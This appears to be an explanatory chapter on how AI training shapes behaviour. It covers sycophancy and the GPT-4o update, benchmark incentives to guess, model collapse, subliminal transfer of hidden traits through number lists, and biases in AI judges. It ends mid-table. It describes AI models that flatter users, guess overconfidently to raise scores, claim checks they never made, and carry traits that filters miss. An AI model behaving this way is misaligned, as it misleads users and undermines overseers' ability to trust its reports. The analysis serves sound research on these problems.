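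The preference for agreeable answers is weaker in the data developers use for training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured how strongly the answers in three public preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right.

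When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The difference may arise because people judge agreement more favourably when the answer is about them. This would fit Sharma and colleagues' results, in which crowd-workers judged answers to somebody else's misconception and usually preferred the truthful one. If so, ratings from an assistant's own users are more likely to reward sycophancy than ratings from paid annotators.

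### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used ratings from its users in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed this on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

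OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

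Two changes can together make training favor flattery, even if neither does so alone and their effects simply add up. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 points below an honest one, and each change raises the flattering reply's relative score by 0.2. With one change, the flattering reply still scores 0.1 lower, and ideal training at β = 0.1 cuts its odds by almost two-thirds. With both, it scores 0.1 higher and its odds rise by a factor of 2.7. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

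The update passed OpenAI's standard tests before release. In A/B tests, which compare versions on small groups of real users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in its release process. It trusted the positive results over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, considers this the biggest mistake. The A/B tests and the new reward both relied partly on whether users liked the answers, so they shared a weakness.

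OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the new version. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new versions early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

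### How much comes from preference training?

The GPT-4o case suggests that a badly chosen reward can make a model more sycophantic, but much of the tendency may exist before preference training begins. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues investigated this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) using SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training.

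The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on each of three models. Every score after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, was at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

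These results don't rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. The preferred answers in the training data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. Yang and colleagues also point out that larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. A small model could therefore learn to seek approval by imitating them. All three models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the pattern may differ in large commercial systems.

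A developer can also introduce sycophancy through the instructions it gives an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect.

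### Confidence and the incentive to guess

A model can express confidence in words or through the probability it assigns to an answer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. The match became noticeably worse after OpenAI trained the model to be an assistant.

The RLHF formula shows one way that training for approval could make a well-calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a pretrained model gives a particular answer a probability of 70% on each of a set of questions, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If a reward model always scores that answer 0.2 points above the alternatives because it sounds more plausible, ideal training at β = 0.1 raises its probability to about 95%, but it is still right only 70% of the time.

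The GPT-4 result is now dated. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent agents' stated confidence is better calibrated, though it often fails to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

Tests can also reward overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) explains why later training doesn't remove them. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

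Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − c(1 − p)

if it answers, and 0 if it says "I don't know". Answering pays when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Setting the cost at t/(1 − t) makes this threshold exactly t. The cost is then 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. The paper itself prints a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that would make answering worthwhile above 67%.

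Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets about 68 right and 32 wrong. With one point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, it scores about 68, while an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know scores 60. If each wrong answer loses three points, the guessing model scores about −28 and the other still scores 60.

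Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to established benchmarks like the programming test SWE-bench, because a separate test for invented answers would leave the other benchmarks still rewarding guesses. They would state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. Grading would then be objective even if the threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

The rule helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right, because an overconfident model will keep answering when it should decline. A model might also learn to decline when a test states a threshold but keep guessing for users who don't mention one.

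The argument also assumes that developers train or choose models partly for their benchmark scores. Even if they do, other rewards can push a model the opposite way, toward not answering. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, models trained against one reward model left most ordinary factual questions unanswered. Too high a penalty could have the same effect.

No single penalty is correct either, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on how people use it. Suppose that, compared with passing a request to staff, a correct decision by the refund assistant saves the shop $5 and a wrong one loses it $45. A wrong decision then loses nine times as much as a correct one saves, so the assistant should decide only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. A student using a chatbot to think of essay topics could accept a much lower threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty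 based on real harms would be better in principle, but consider it impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users.

### Steadier answers can still be wrong

The training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant can also make its answers more consistent. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 1,235 subjective survey questions. They reworded the answer scales and changed the order of the options, then compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of each model. The pretrained models were very unstable. They tended to favour the first option and sometimes gave the opposite answer when only the scale changed. Instruction tuning roughly halved the variance of the responses.

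Answers that vary less can still be less accurate. The average squared error of a set of answers is their variance plus the square of their bias, which is the distance between their average and the true value. Suppose a model is estimating a population's average opinion on a five-point scale, and the true figure is 3. If its answers average 3.2 with a variance of 1, the error is 1.04. If tuning halves the variance but moves the average to 4, the error rises to 1.5. Kandlinger and colleagues used opinion questions, which have no correct answers that could reveal such a shift.

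A test that changes only the answer scale also can't detect sycophancy, because the user expresses no view. In Yang and colleagues' study, all three models were less likely to abandon correct answers when challenged after supervised fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining. But their rate of social sycophancy, which includes validating users and accepting their framing of a problem, rose from 41–53% to 75–84%.

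## What happens when a system is trained on the outputs of other systems?

Developers often train a new model on text that an older one wrote. The new model can pick up the older one's skills from this text, but also its habits, as OpenAI's models did with the habit of mentioning goblins. Model-written text reaches new models through distillation, synthetic training data and the web.

The shop might distil a large commercial model, the teacher, by having it answer 20,000 refund requests and then fine-tuning a cheaper model, the student, on the replies. If the shop has access to the teacher's token probabilities, it can train the student to match those instead, which is called soft-label distillation. The probabilities might show that the teacher put 60% on refusing and 40% on approving, where a written reply would show only the refusal. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text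 and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, so the training also covers how to continue after the student's own mistakes.

Developers have models write synthetic training data, including practice problems, textbook-style passages and sample conversations. Sometimes the model that writes the data is closely related to the model trained on it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) mentions developers who fine-tune a pretrained open model on conversations that its own assistant version wrote.

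The web route is accidental, and developers usually can't tell which model wrote a page or what instructions it had.

### How repeated copying loses variety

If each new model learns only from the previous one's output, variety shrinks over the generations. Researchers call this model collapse. A normal distribution (the bell curve) shows how it happens, because its mean and variance (how spread out it is) describe it completely.

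Suppose the true variance is σ². Draw n samples, estimate the mean as their average, and estimate the variance as their average squared distance from that estimated mean. The estimated mean lies slightly closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the estimated variance is slightly too small. On average it is (1 − 1/n)σ². Now draw n new samples from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to them, and repeat. After t rounds the expected variance is

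σ²(1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, about 37% of the original variance is left on average after 100 rounds. Most chains keep less than this, because a few that keep much more pull up the average. Half keep less than about 13%. The mean also drifts, because each estimate of it is slightly off and nothing corrects the error.

Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n when estimating variance, which keeps the expected variance at σ². But the variance in a typical chain still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction the variance shrinks to zero if the copying continues indefinitely.

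Rare items in text disappear in a similar way. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 comes from someone who received the product as a gift, and each new model is trained only on 1,000 requests that the previous model wrote. There is a 37% chance that the first batch contains no gift requests. A model that matches this batch exactly will never write one, so later models won't be trained on any. Shumailov and colleagues show that only one item eventually remains, and that each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. Gift requests therefore have a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing.

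In early collapse, a model loses rare items from the original data, and by late collapse its output bears little resemblance to that data. Small samples are the main cause, but a model can also be too simple to represent the data, or the training procedure can fail to find the best fit. These errors build up as each generation of models trains on the output of the last.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on real text reduced the model's perplexity on real articles from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Later generations, which were trained only on the previous generation's text, lost 20 to 28 points of that improvement. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original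 text, the loss was minor. According to Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*, nearly all the models trained recursively tended to repeat phrases.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made things worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations and skips unlikely ones, so some variety would have disappeared however much text the models wrote.

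### What changes when developers keep the old data

In these experiments, new text replaced most or all of the old text. Developers don't normally delete their human-written data when a new model comes out, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two methods, replacing the data in each round and adding to it.

They worked out the difference for linear regression, a simple model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose the model has d weights, each round supplies T data points, and random noise with variance σ² affects each point. After n rounds the expected error is

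Replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so with accumulation the error is never more than about 64% higher than it was after the first round. With replacement, the error after 100 rounds is 100 times what it was after the first.

In this set-up, fitting all n batches together gives the average of the fits to each batch. The fits to the n − 1 older batches average to the previous model, and the fit to the new batch is the previous model plus fresh noise. The fresh noise therefore enters the new model with a weight of 1/n, and adds 1/n² as much to the squared error as it would if the model were fitted to the new batch alone.

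Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Error rose over the generations when new stories replaced old ones, and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Replacing the old stories with a growing set of purely synthetic ones only slowed the rise in error, so the benefit didn't come from the amount of text alone. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data was also synthetic.

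Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. Error still rose, though slowly, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses. Models can therefore lose rare features even when their error stays bounded.

The two papers' findings are closer than their titles suggest, since Shumailov and colleagues also found that some original data helps a lot. Part of the remaining disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term only for error that keeps growing, while others use it for a loss of variety or a build-up of earlier models' quirks. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes research in which accumulating data left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone, because so much of the data was synthetic.

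#### What filtering changes

Since 2025, more research has studied synthetic data that is checked before use, which is closer to what developers do. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that, in linear regression, filtered data can improve a model instead of degrading it. The effect depends on the amount of synthetic data and on the verifier's strictness and bias. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on a verified subset of synthetic data did much better than models trained on unfiltered synthetic data, and in some settings better than models trained on the full human-written dataset.

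Suppose the refund assistant makes the right decision 70% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right decisions and 20% of its wrong ones. Then 91% of the accepted decisions are right. If the shop trains a student on these, filters the student's decisions in the same way, and trains a second student on the result, the second student will be right 98% of the time, provided each student is as accurate as its training data.

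The process also compounds the checker's mistakes. If the checker has the rule for gifts backwards, it might accept 20% of the right decisions on gifts and 90% of the wrong ones. Two rounds would then cut accuracy on gift requests from 70% to 34% and then to 10%. Gift requests are rare, so the overall score would still improve.

### What a student inherits besides skill

A student model learns its teacher's errors as readily as the correct answers. If the teacher has learned the wrong refund deadline, training on more of its outputs will only reinforce the student's mistake.

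Distillation can also make a student overconfident. Suppose the teacher gives a 60% probability to refusing a certain kind of request and 40% to approving it. At temperature zero, all of the teacher's replies will be refusals, and a student that matches them will give refusing a probability of nearly 100%. Sampling the replies at normal temperature, or using soft labels, preserves the 60–40 split.

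A small student model can also copy a large teacher's statements of confidence without having the knowledge behind them. Suppose the teacher writes "I'm 90% sure" on questions it gets right 90% of the time. If the student uses the same phrase on those questions but gets only 60% of them right, it is badly calibrated even though its teacher was well calibrated.

The student may copy other signs of competence. Suppose the teacher begins its replies with "I've checked your order" because it has looked the order up. If the training data contains the replies but not the database queries, the student will learn to write the sentence without checking anything. The shop can catch this by comparing the student's decisions with the order records, but probably not by reading the student's replies.

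A student model can pick up its teacher's style even when the training task is unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text, and found that a student picked up aspects of its teacher's wording from an unrelated visual task with numbers.

### Traits hidden in number sequences

That result is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025 and published a version of their work in *Nature* in 2026.

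In the standard experiment, researchers give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune the student, a copy of the original model without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings, it often answers "owl".

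The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they updated all its parameters and 87% of the time when they used a very small adapter.

An adapter is a way to fine-tune a model by training relatively few parameters. The developer freezes the original parameters and, for each matrix of them, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million parameters, but a rank-1 addition to it has only 8,000.

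#### Why numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical argument for the case where teacher and student start with identical parameters. Suppose training gave the teacher its love of owls by changing those parameters by a small amount Δ. On any given inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its parameters change by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

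Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

The dot product of the student's and teacher's parameter updates can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any inputs, including lists of numbers, therefore moves the student partly in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it is. If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different Jacobian (the derivative of its outputs with respect to its parameters), and the argument no longer holds.

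The result covers only one small step, so it doesn't establish whether the student will change enough to start naming owls. It also assumes that the trait came from a change in parameters, while most experiments use a system prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that in those experiments the system prompt acts roughly like a steering vector, a fixed addition to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce it. The students in that study learned the vector every time, even when their answers didn't show the preference.

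#### Is it an artefact?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argued that the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual method for training adapters. In its experiments, the effect peaked at an intermediate rank and disappeared when all the parameters were trained. Feng and colleagues dispute this. Small adapters need a higher learning rate (larger training steps), but Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every size. With the rate tuned for each size, the smallest adapters showed the strongest effect. Training all the parameters also produced a strong effect with 500,000 examples.

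Feng and colleagues suggest that "this model loves cats" is a simple explanation for thousands of slightly odd number choices. A student with a large adapter can memorise the lists instead, but memorising gets harder as the number of different lists grows. Training the larger adapters 40 times on 10,000 lists had less effect than training them twice on 26,000 lists. The researchers chose the learning rate that gave the strongest preference in each case, so their figures show what can happen, not what a typical developer would see. Still, small adapters and large datasets are both common, and a developer might have expected either to make training safer.

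The student's system prompt also affects how strongly it shows a teacher's preference. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lists generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. When given the system prompt used in training, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Without a system prompt, the rate never rose above about 13%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

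#### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass a preference between different models mostly failed. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for weaker effects by training thousands of small student models on number lists. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

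| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student don't need a shared starting point, but having one makes the effect much stronger when the student learns from text. With on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's base model. A few hundred distinct texts also produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000, whereas experiments with written outputs usually need tens of thousands of examples. Soft labels can reveal a preference more directly than text because they include the teacher's probability for "bear" even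 where the word never appears. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

#### What happens over several generations

Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models, each trained on number lists generated by the previous one. The first teacher, which they had fine-tuned to prefer owls, mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 56% after one generation and 21% after ten, while the original model, before fine-tuning, never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers ran only three chains, and chose two of them because their teachers produced many usable lists.

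Without the system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls altogether. But on every question, their internal activity was still shifted from the original model's toward the teacher's. A developer who tests a student under only one system prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait.

The preference faded over the generations. Vo and colleagues cite a similar experiment on seven traits, using ordinary text, in which the traits usually weakened or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew, the model's writing got worse. Both experiments started each generation from a fresh copy of the original model, so they don't show what happens when a developer keeps training the same model.

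Most of this research concerns harmless preferences in small models. However, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits related to the teacher's own can also become stronger in the student, so a test for one trait may be too narrow.

### When training on model outputs helps

The same process can pass on useful skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a teacher to count how often a letter appears in a list of about a dozen words. A student then learned from the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with counting. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% on 3,300 test questions, closing a little under half of the gap to the teacher's 95.2%. Because the student could already count letters to some extent, the experiment doesn't show that a student can learn an entirely new skill this way. The researchers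 measured accuracy but not whether the student gave the same answer on repeated runs.

Distillation can improve consistency if the developer combines several of the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher makes the right decision on a certain kind of late request 70% of the time. If the developer runs it 15 times on each request and keeps the majority decision, about 95% of the training examples will be right. A student that learns the underlying rule from these examples will be more accurate and more consistent than a single run of the teacher.

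But if the teacher is right only 30% of the time on gift requests, 95% of the majority decisions on those requests will be wrong. The student will be more consistent on them too, but almost always wrong, so the shop also needs to check the majority decisions against its policy.

### Safeguards

#### Records of origin

For each synthetic example, a developer can record which model and version wrote it, the system prompt and temperature, and any filter it passed through. If a model turns out to have a fault, the developer can then find and remove the examples it wrote. *model collapse* (2024), a blog post about Shumailov and colleagues' paper, notes that they called for coordination across the field to track where data comes from.

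Records of which model produced the training data also make hidden traits easier to find. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied a variant of subliminal learning in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a filter removes every explicit reference to the topic it was biased towards. They measured how the teacher's answers differed in meaning from an unbiased model's, and used the difference to guess the topic. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their guesses scored 0.83 when they knew which model was the teacher and 0.46 when they didn't.

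*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents another method, which needs less information. It searches for a system prompt that would make the training data more probable. For one set of owl data, the search produced a description of an assistant "passionately in love with" owls.

There are usually no records of where web text came from. A watermark, a slight statistical bias that a developer builds into a model's choice of words, can partly make up for this. Vo and colleagues describe research in which a teacher model's watermark left a faint trace in a student model trained on its outputs, and a purpose-built test could detect that trace. This works only if the teacher's developer added a watermark.

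#### Human data in the mix

In the bell-curve example, suppose 10 of the 100 samples in each round are new draws from the original distribution. The expected variance then settles at about 95% of its starting value instead of shrinking towards zero. A small but steady supply of human data can therefore preserve most of the variety.

Including some human data does much less to correct an error that the synthetic examples share. If 10% of the examples give the correct 30-day window and 90% give 60 days, a student model that matches its data will still be wrong nine times out of ten. The shop has to correct or remove the synthetic examples. It also has to add examples of rare cases separately, since a random tenth of the human data may include very few gift requests.

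#### Independent checks

A check is most useful when it can't make the same mistakes as the teacher. For example, a program can run code against tests, and the shop can compare a refund decision with the delivery date in its database. Another language model used as the checker may have learned the same misconception from the same web pages, and will then accept the teacher's wrong answers. The shop should also look at what the checker rejects, because a strict filter can remove unusual requests along with bad answers.

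Filtering for content has limits. In the number experiments, every example was a valid list of numbers, so a filter for mentions of owls would have found nothing to remove. Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors also consider how the developer will use the data, because the same examples can have almost no effect on one student model and a strong effect on another.

#### Teachers from different model families

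Using several unrelated teachers reduces errors that only one of them makes. If three teachers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. As with ensembles of reward models, the benefit shrinks when the teachers share errors, for example because they learned from similar web text or from each other's outputs.

A teacher from a different model family than the student is also less likely to pass on a hidden preference through number lists. This protection is weaker for ordinary text and soft labels. Feng and colleagues note that preferences have passed between model families through filtered answers to everyday instructions, probably because the answers still contained faint hints of the topic. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, which used soft labels, the preference passed between models in 26 of 30 pairs of different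 models, including pairs from different families.

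## How reliable are AI judges as a source of feedback?

A language model can help train another by writing answers for it to copy or by grading its answers. A model that does the grading is called an AI judge. The shop might show a judge two replies to the same late refund request and ask which is better, or show it one reply and ask for a score.

AI judges are cheap and fast. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges, with list prices from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens, so reading 2,000 tokens to compare two replies costs at most a cent. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a cost of about $12 for a judge over 50 steps of reinforcement learning. A judge can also apply written principles. If a shop changes its refund policy, it can edit the judge's instructions and regrade all its old replies overnight.

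### From constitutions to rubrics

Anthropic popularised this approach in 2022 with constitutional AI. The developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. The model drafts answers, criticises each draft against a principle and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons. In the original version, AI feedback covered harmlessness, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. Researchers call reinforcement learning on a model's comparisons "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF). *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) also describes later "self-rewarding" methods, in which a model generates the rewards for its own training.

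Many recent methods use a judge's scores directly as the reward. The developer writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the judge checks each one. According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), this is increasingly the default for open-ended tasks. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. Dividing by 4 gives a score s between 0 and 1, and each criterion has a weight w. The rubric reward is the weighted average

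Σ w·s / Σ w

It makes up half of the total reward. The other half depends on format, citations and use of the search tool.

The shop's rubric might give a weight of 3 to applying the 30-day limit, 1 to explaining the decision and 1 to politeness. A reply that scores 1, 0.5 and 1 on these criteria gets a weighted average of 0.9. If the judge misreads the delivery date and gives 0 for the first criterion, the average falls to 0.3.

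Some developers have the model judge itself. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a copy of the model being trained compares the model's reasoning about a recording with a reference, and the result is added to a reward for the right final answer.

### Swapped answers and repeated runs

Researchers test whether a judge favours the answer in a particular position by showing it the same two answers in both orders. Norman and colleagues ran this test on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers, and on JudgeBench, a harder test in which one answer is objectively better. The typical judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on the harder test. Small judges can do much worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports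 contradictory verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

Norman and colleagues also measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure probably includes more than position bias. If Llama 3.3 70B never declared a tie, its distance of 5.7 points would require at least 11% of its verdicts to change, so ties or differences between the test runs must explain part of that distance.

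The way researchers read a verdict can also make judges look more sensitive to answer order than they are. Some researchers don't let the judge write a reply, and instead take the verdict to which it assigns the highest probability as a first token. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs on which judges didn't naturally begin with a verdict. Swapping the answers changed 90% of the forced verdicts, compared with 48% of those the judges reached after writing. Accuracy barely differed between the two methods in most conditions, so checking accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference in consistency.

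If an AI judge prefers whichever answer comes first, the harm in training depends on how the developer orders the answers. If the order is random, the preference acts like random label errors and only weakens the reward. If the new model's answer always comes first, it is favoured every time.

Researchers test repeatability by giving a judge the same comparison many times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 29 comparisons 50 times each with two small OpenAI models as judges, at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, though the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and their order varied randomly between runs, so the 13.6% includes the effect of position.

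A strong judge can be very consistent on clearer questions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent in each of 774 runs had admitted that its work was incomplete, left this out, or claimed to have finished. When the researchers repeated each judgement eight times, 91% of the cases got the same verdict every time.

A judge can be consistent and still be biased. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability that Norman and colleagues measured, 0.992, and also the strongest apparent position bias.

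### When scores and choices disagree

A judge may give two answers nearly equal scores but still choose one of them fairly consistently. Yagubyan's judges scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 10, and the average gap between the two answers in a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

The two methods don't necessarily contradict each other, because a judge that gives both answers a 9 may still detect a real difference too small for the scale to show. But a choice between two answers doesn't show how much better the winner is. If a judge chooses one answer in 86% of runs, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward 1.8 points higher, even if the judge rates the two almost equally good. A developer who collects both scores and choices can treat such a pair as a near-tie.

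### Length, style and the judge's own answers

Early judges favoured longer answers more than people did. Norman and colleagues tested 21 newer judges and found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in answer length and the verdict. That is surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge would show some correlation if longer answers were usually better. The researchers used a single set of instructions and don't claim that the bias has disappeared.

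A more direct test is to add harmless padding to an answer and measure how the verdict changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a length bias on this test of 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and roughly 0.13 for recent MiniMax models. So newer judges may still favour padded answers even when their verdicts on ordinary answers hardly correlate with length.

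Formatting can have a larger effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with and without markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. People preferred the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. A reward model that learned the human rate exactly would give markdown a bonus of 0.28. Learning from any of the other four judges would raise the bonus to between 1.0 and 3.5.

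Judges may also favour answers that they wrote themselves. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites 2024 research that found this, but Norman and colleagues didn't test for it. A fair test has to allow for the fact that the judge's answers might be better. If a judge chooses its own answers over a rival's 70% of the time and people choose them 60% of the time, only the extra 10 percentage points suggest bias.

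### When the author is also the evaluator

Many agents review their own work before submitting it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models apply a concept the same way when they write and when they evaluate. They drew 491 concepts from five benchmarks and tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In each of the 12 tests, a model produces something with a specified property and then, in a separate request, has to recognise or apply that property. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. In another, it gives an example of a concept and then judges whether the example is valid. In a third, it has to give a correct answer with an incomplete explanation, then judge whether the explanation is incomplete.

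Models could usually recognise their own valid examples, but they were no better than chance at recognising gaps they had been told to leave in their explanations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.89 on average for valid examples and −0.08 for incomplete explanations.

The researchers then measured how often each model repeated a set of medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes. Of two models with equal accuracy on a medical exam, the one with a 0.2 higher agreement score had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

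A reviewer catches a mistake only by disagreeing with whoever made it, so high agreement can let mistakes through. If the refund assistant wrongly applies a 60-day window, a copy of it will approve a refund on day 45 for the same reason. But random disagreement doesn't help either. The table shows three hypothetical reviewers of an assistant that decides correctly 80% of the time.

| Reviewer | Right decisions approved | Wrong decisions approved | Overall agreement | Accuracy of approved decisions |
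|---|---|---|---|---|
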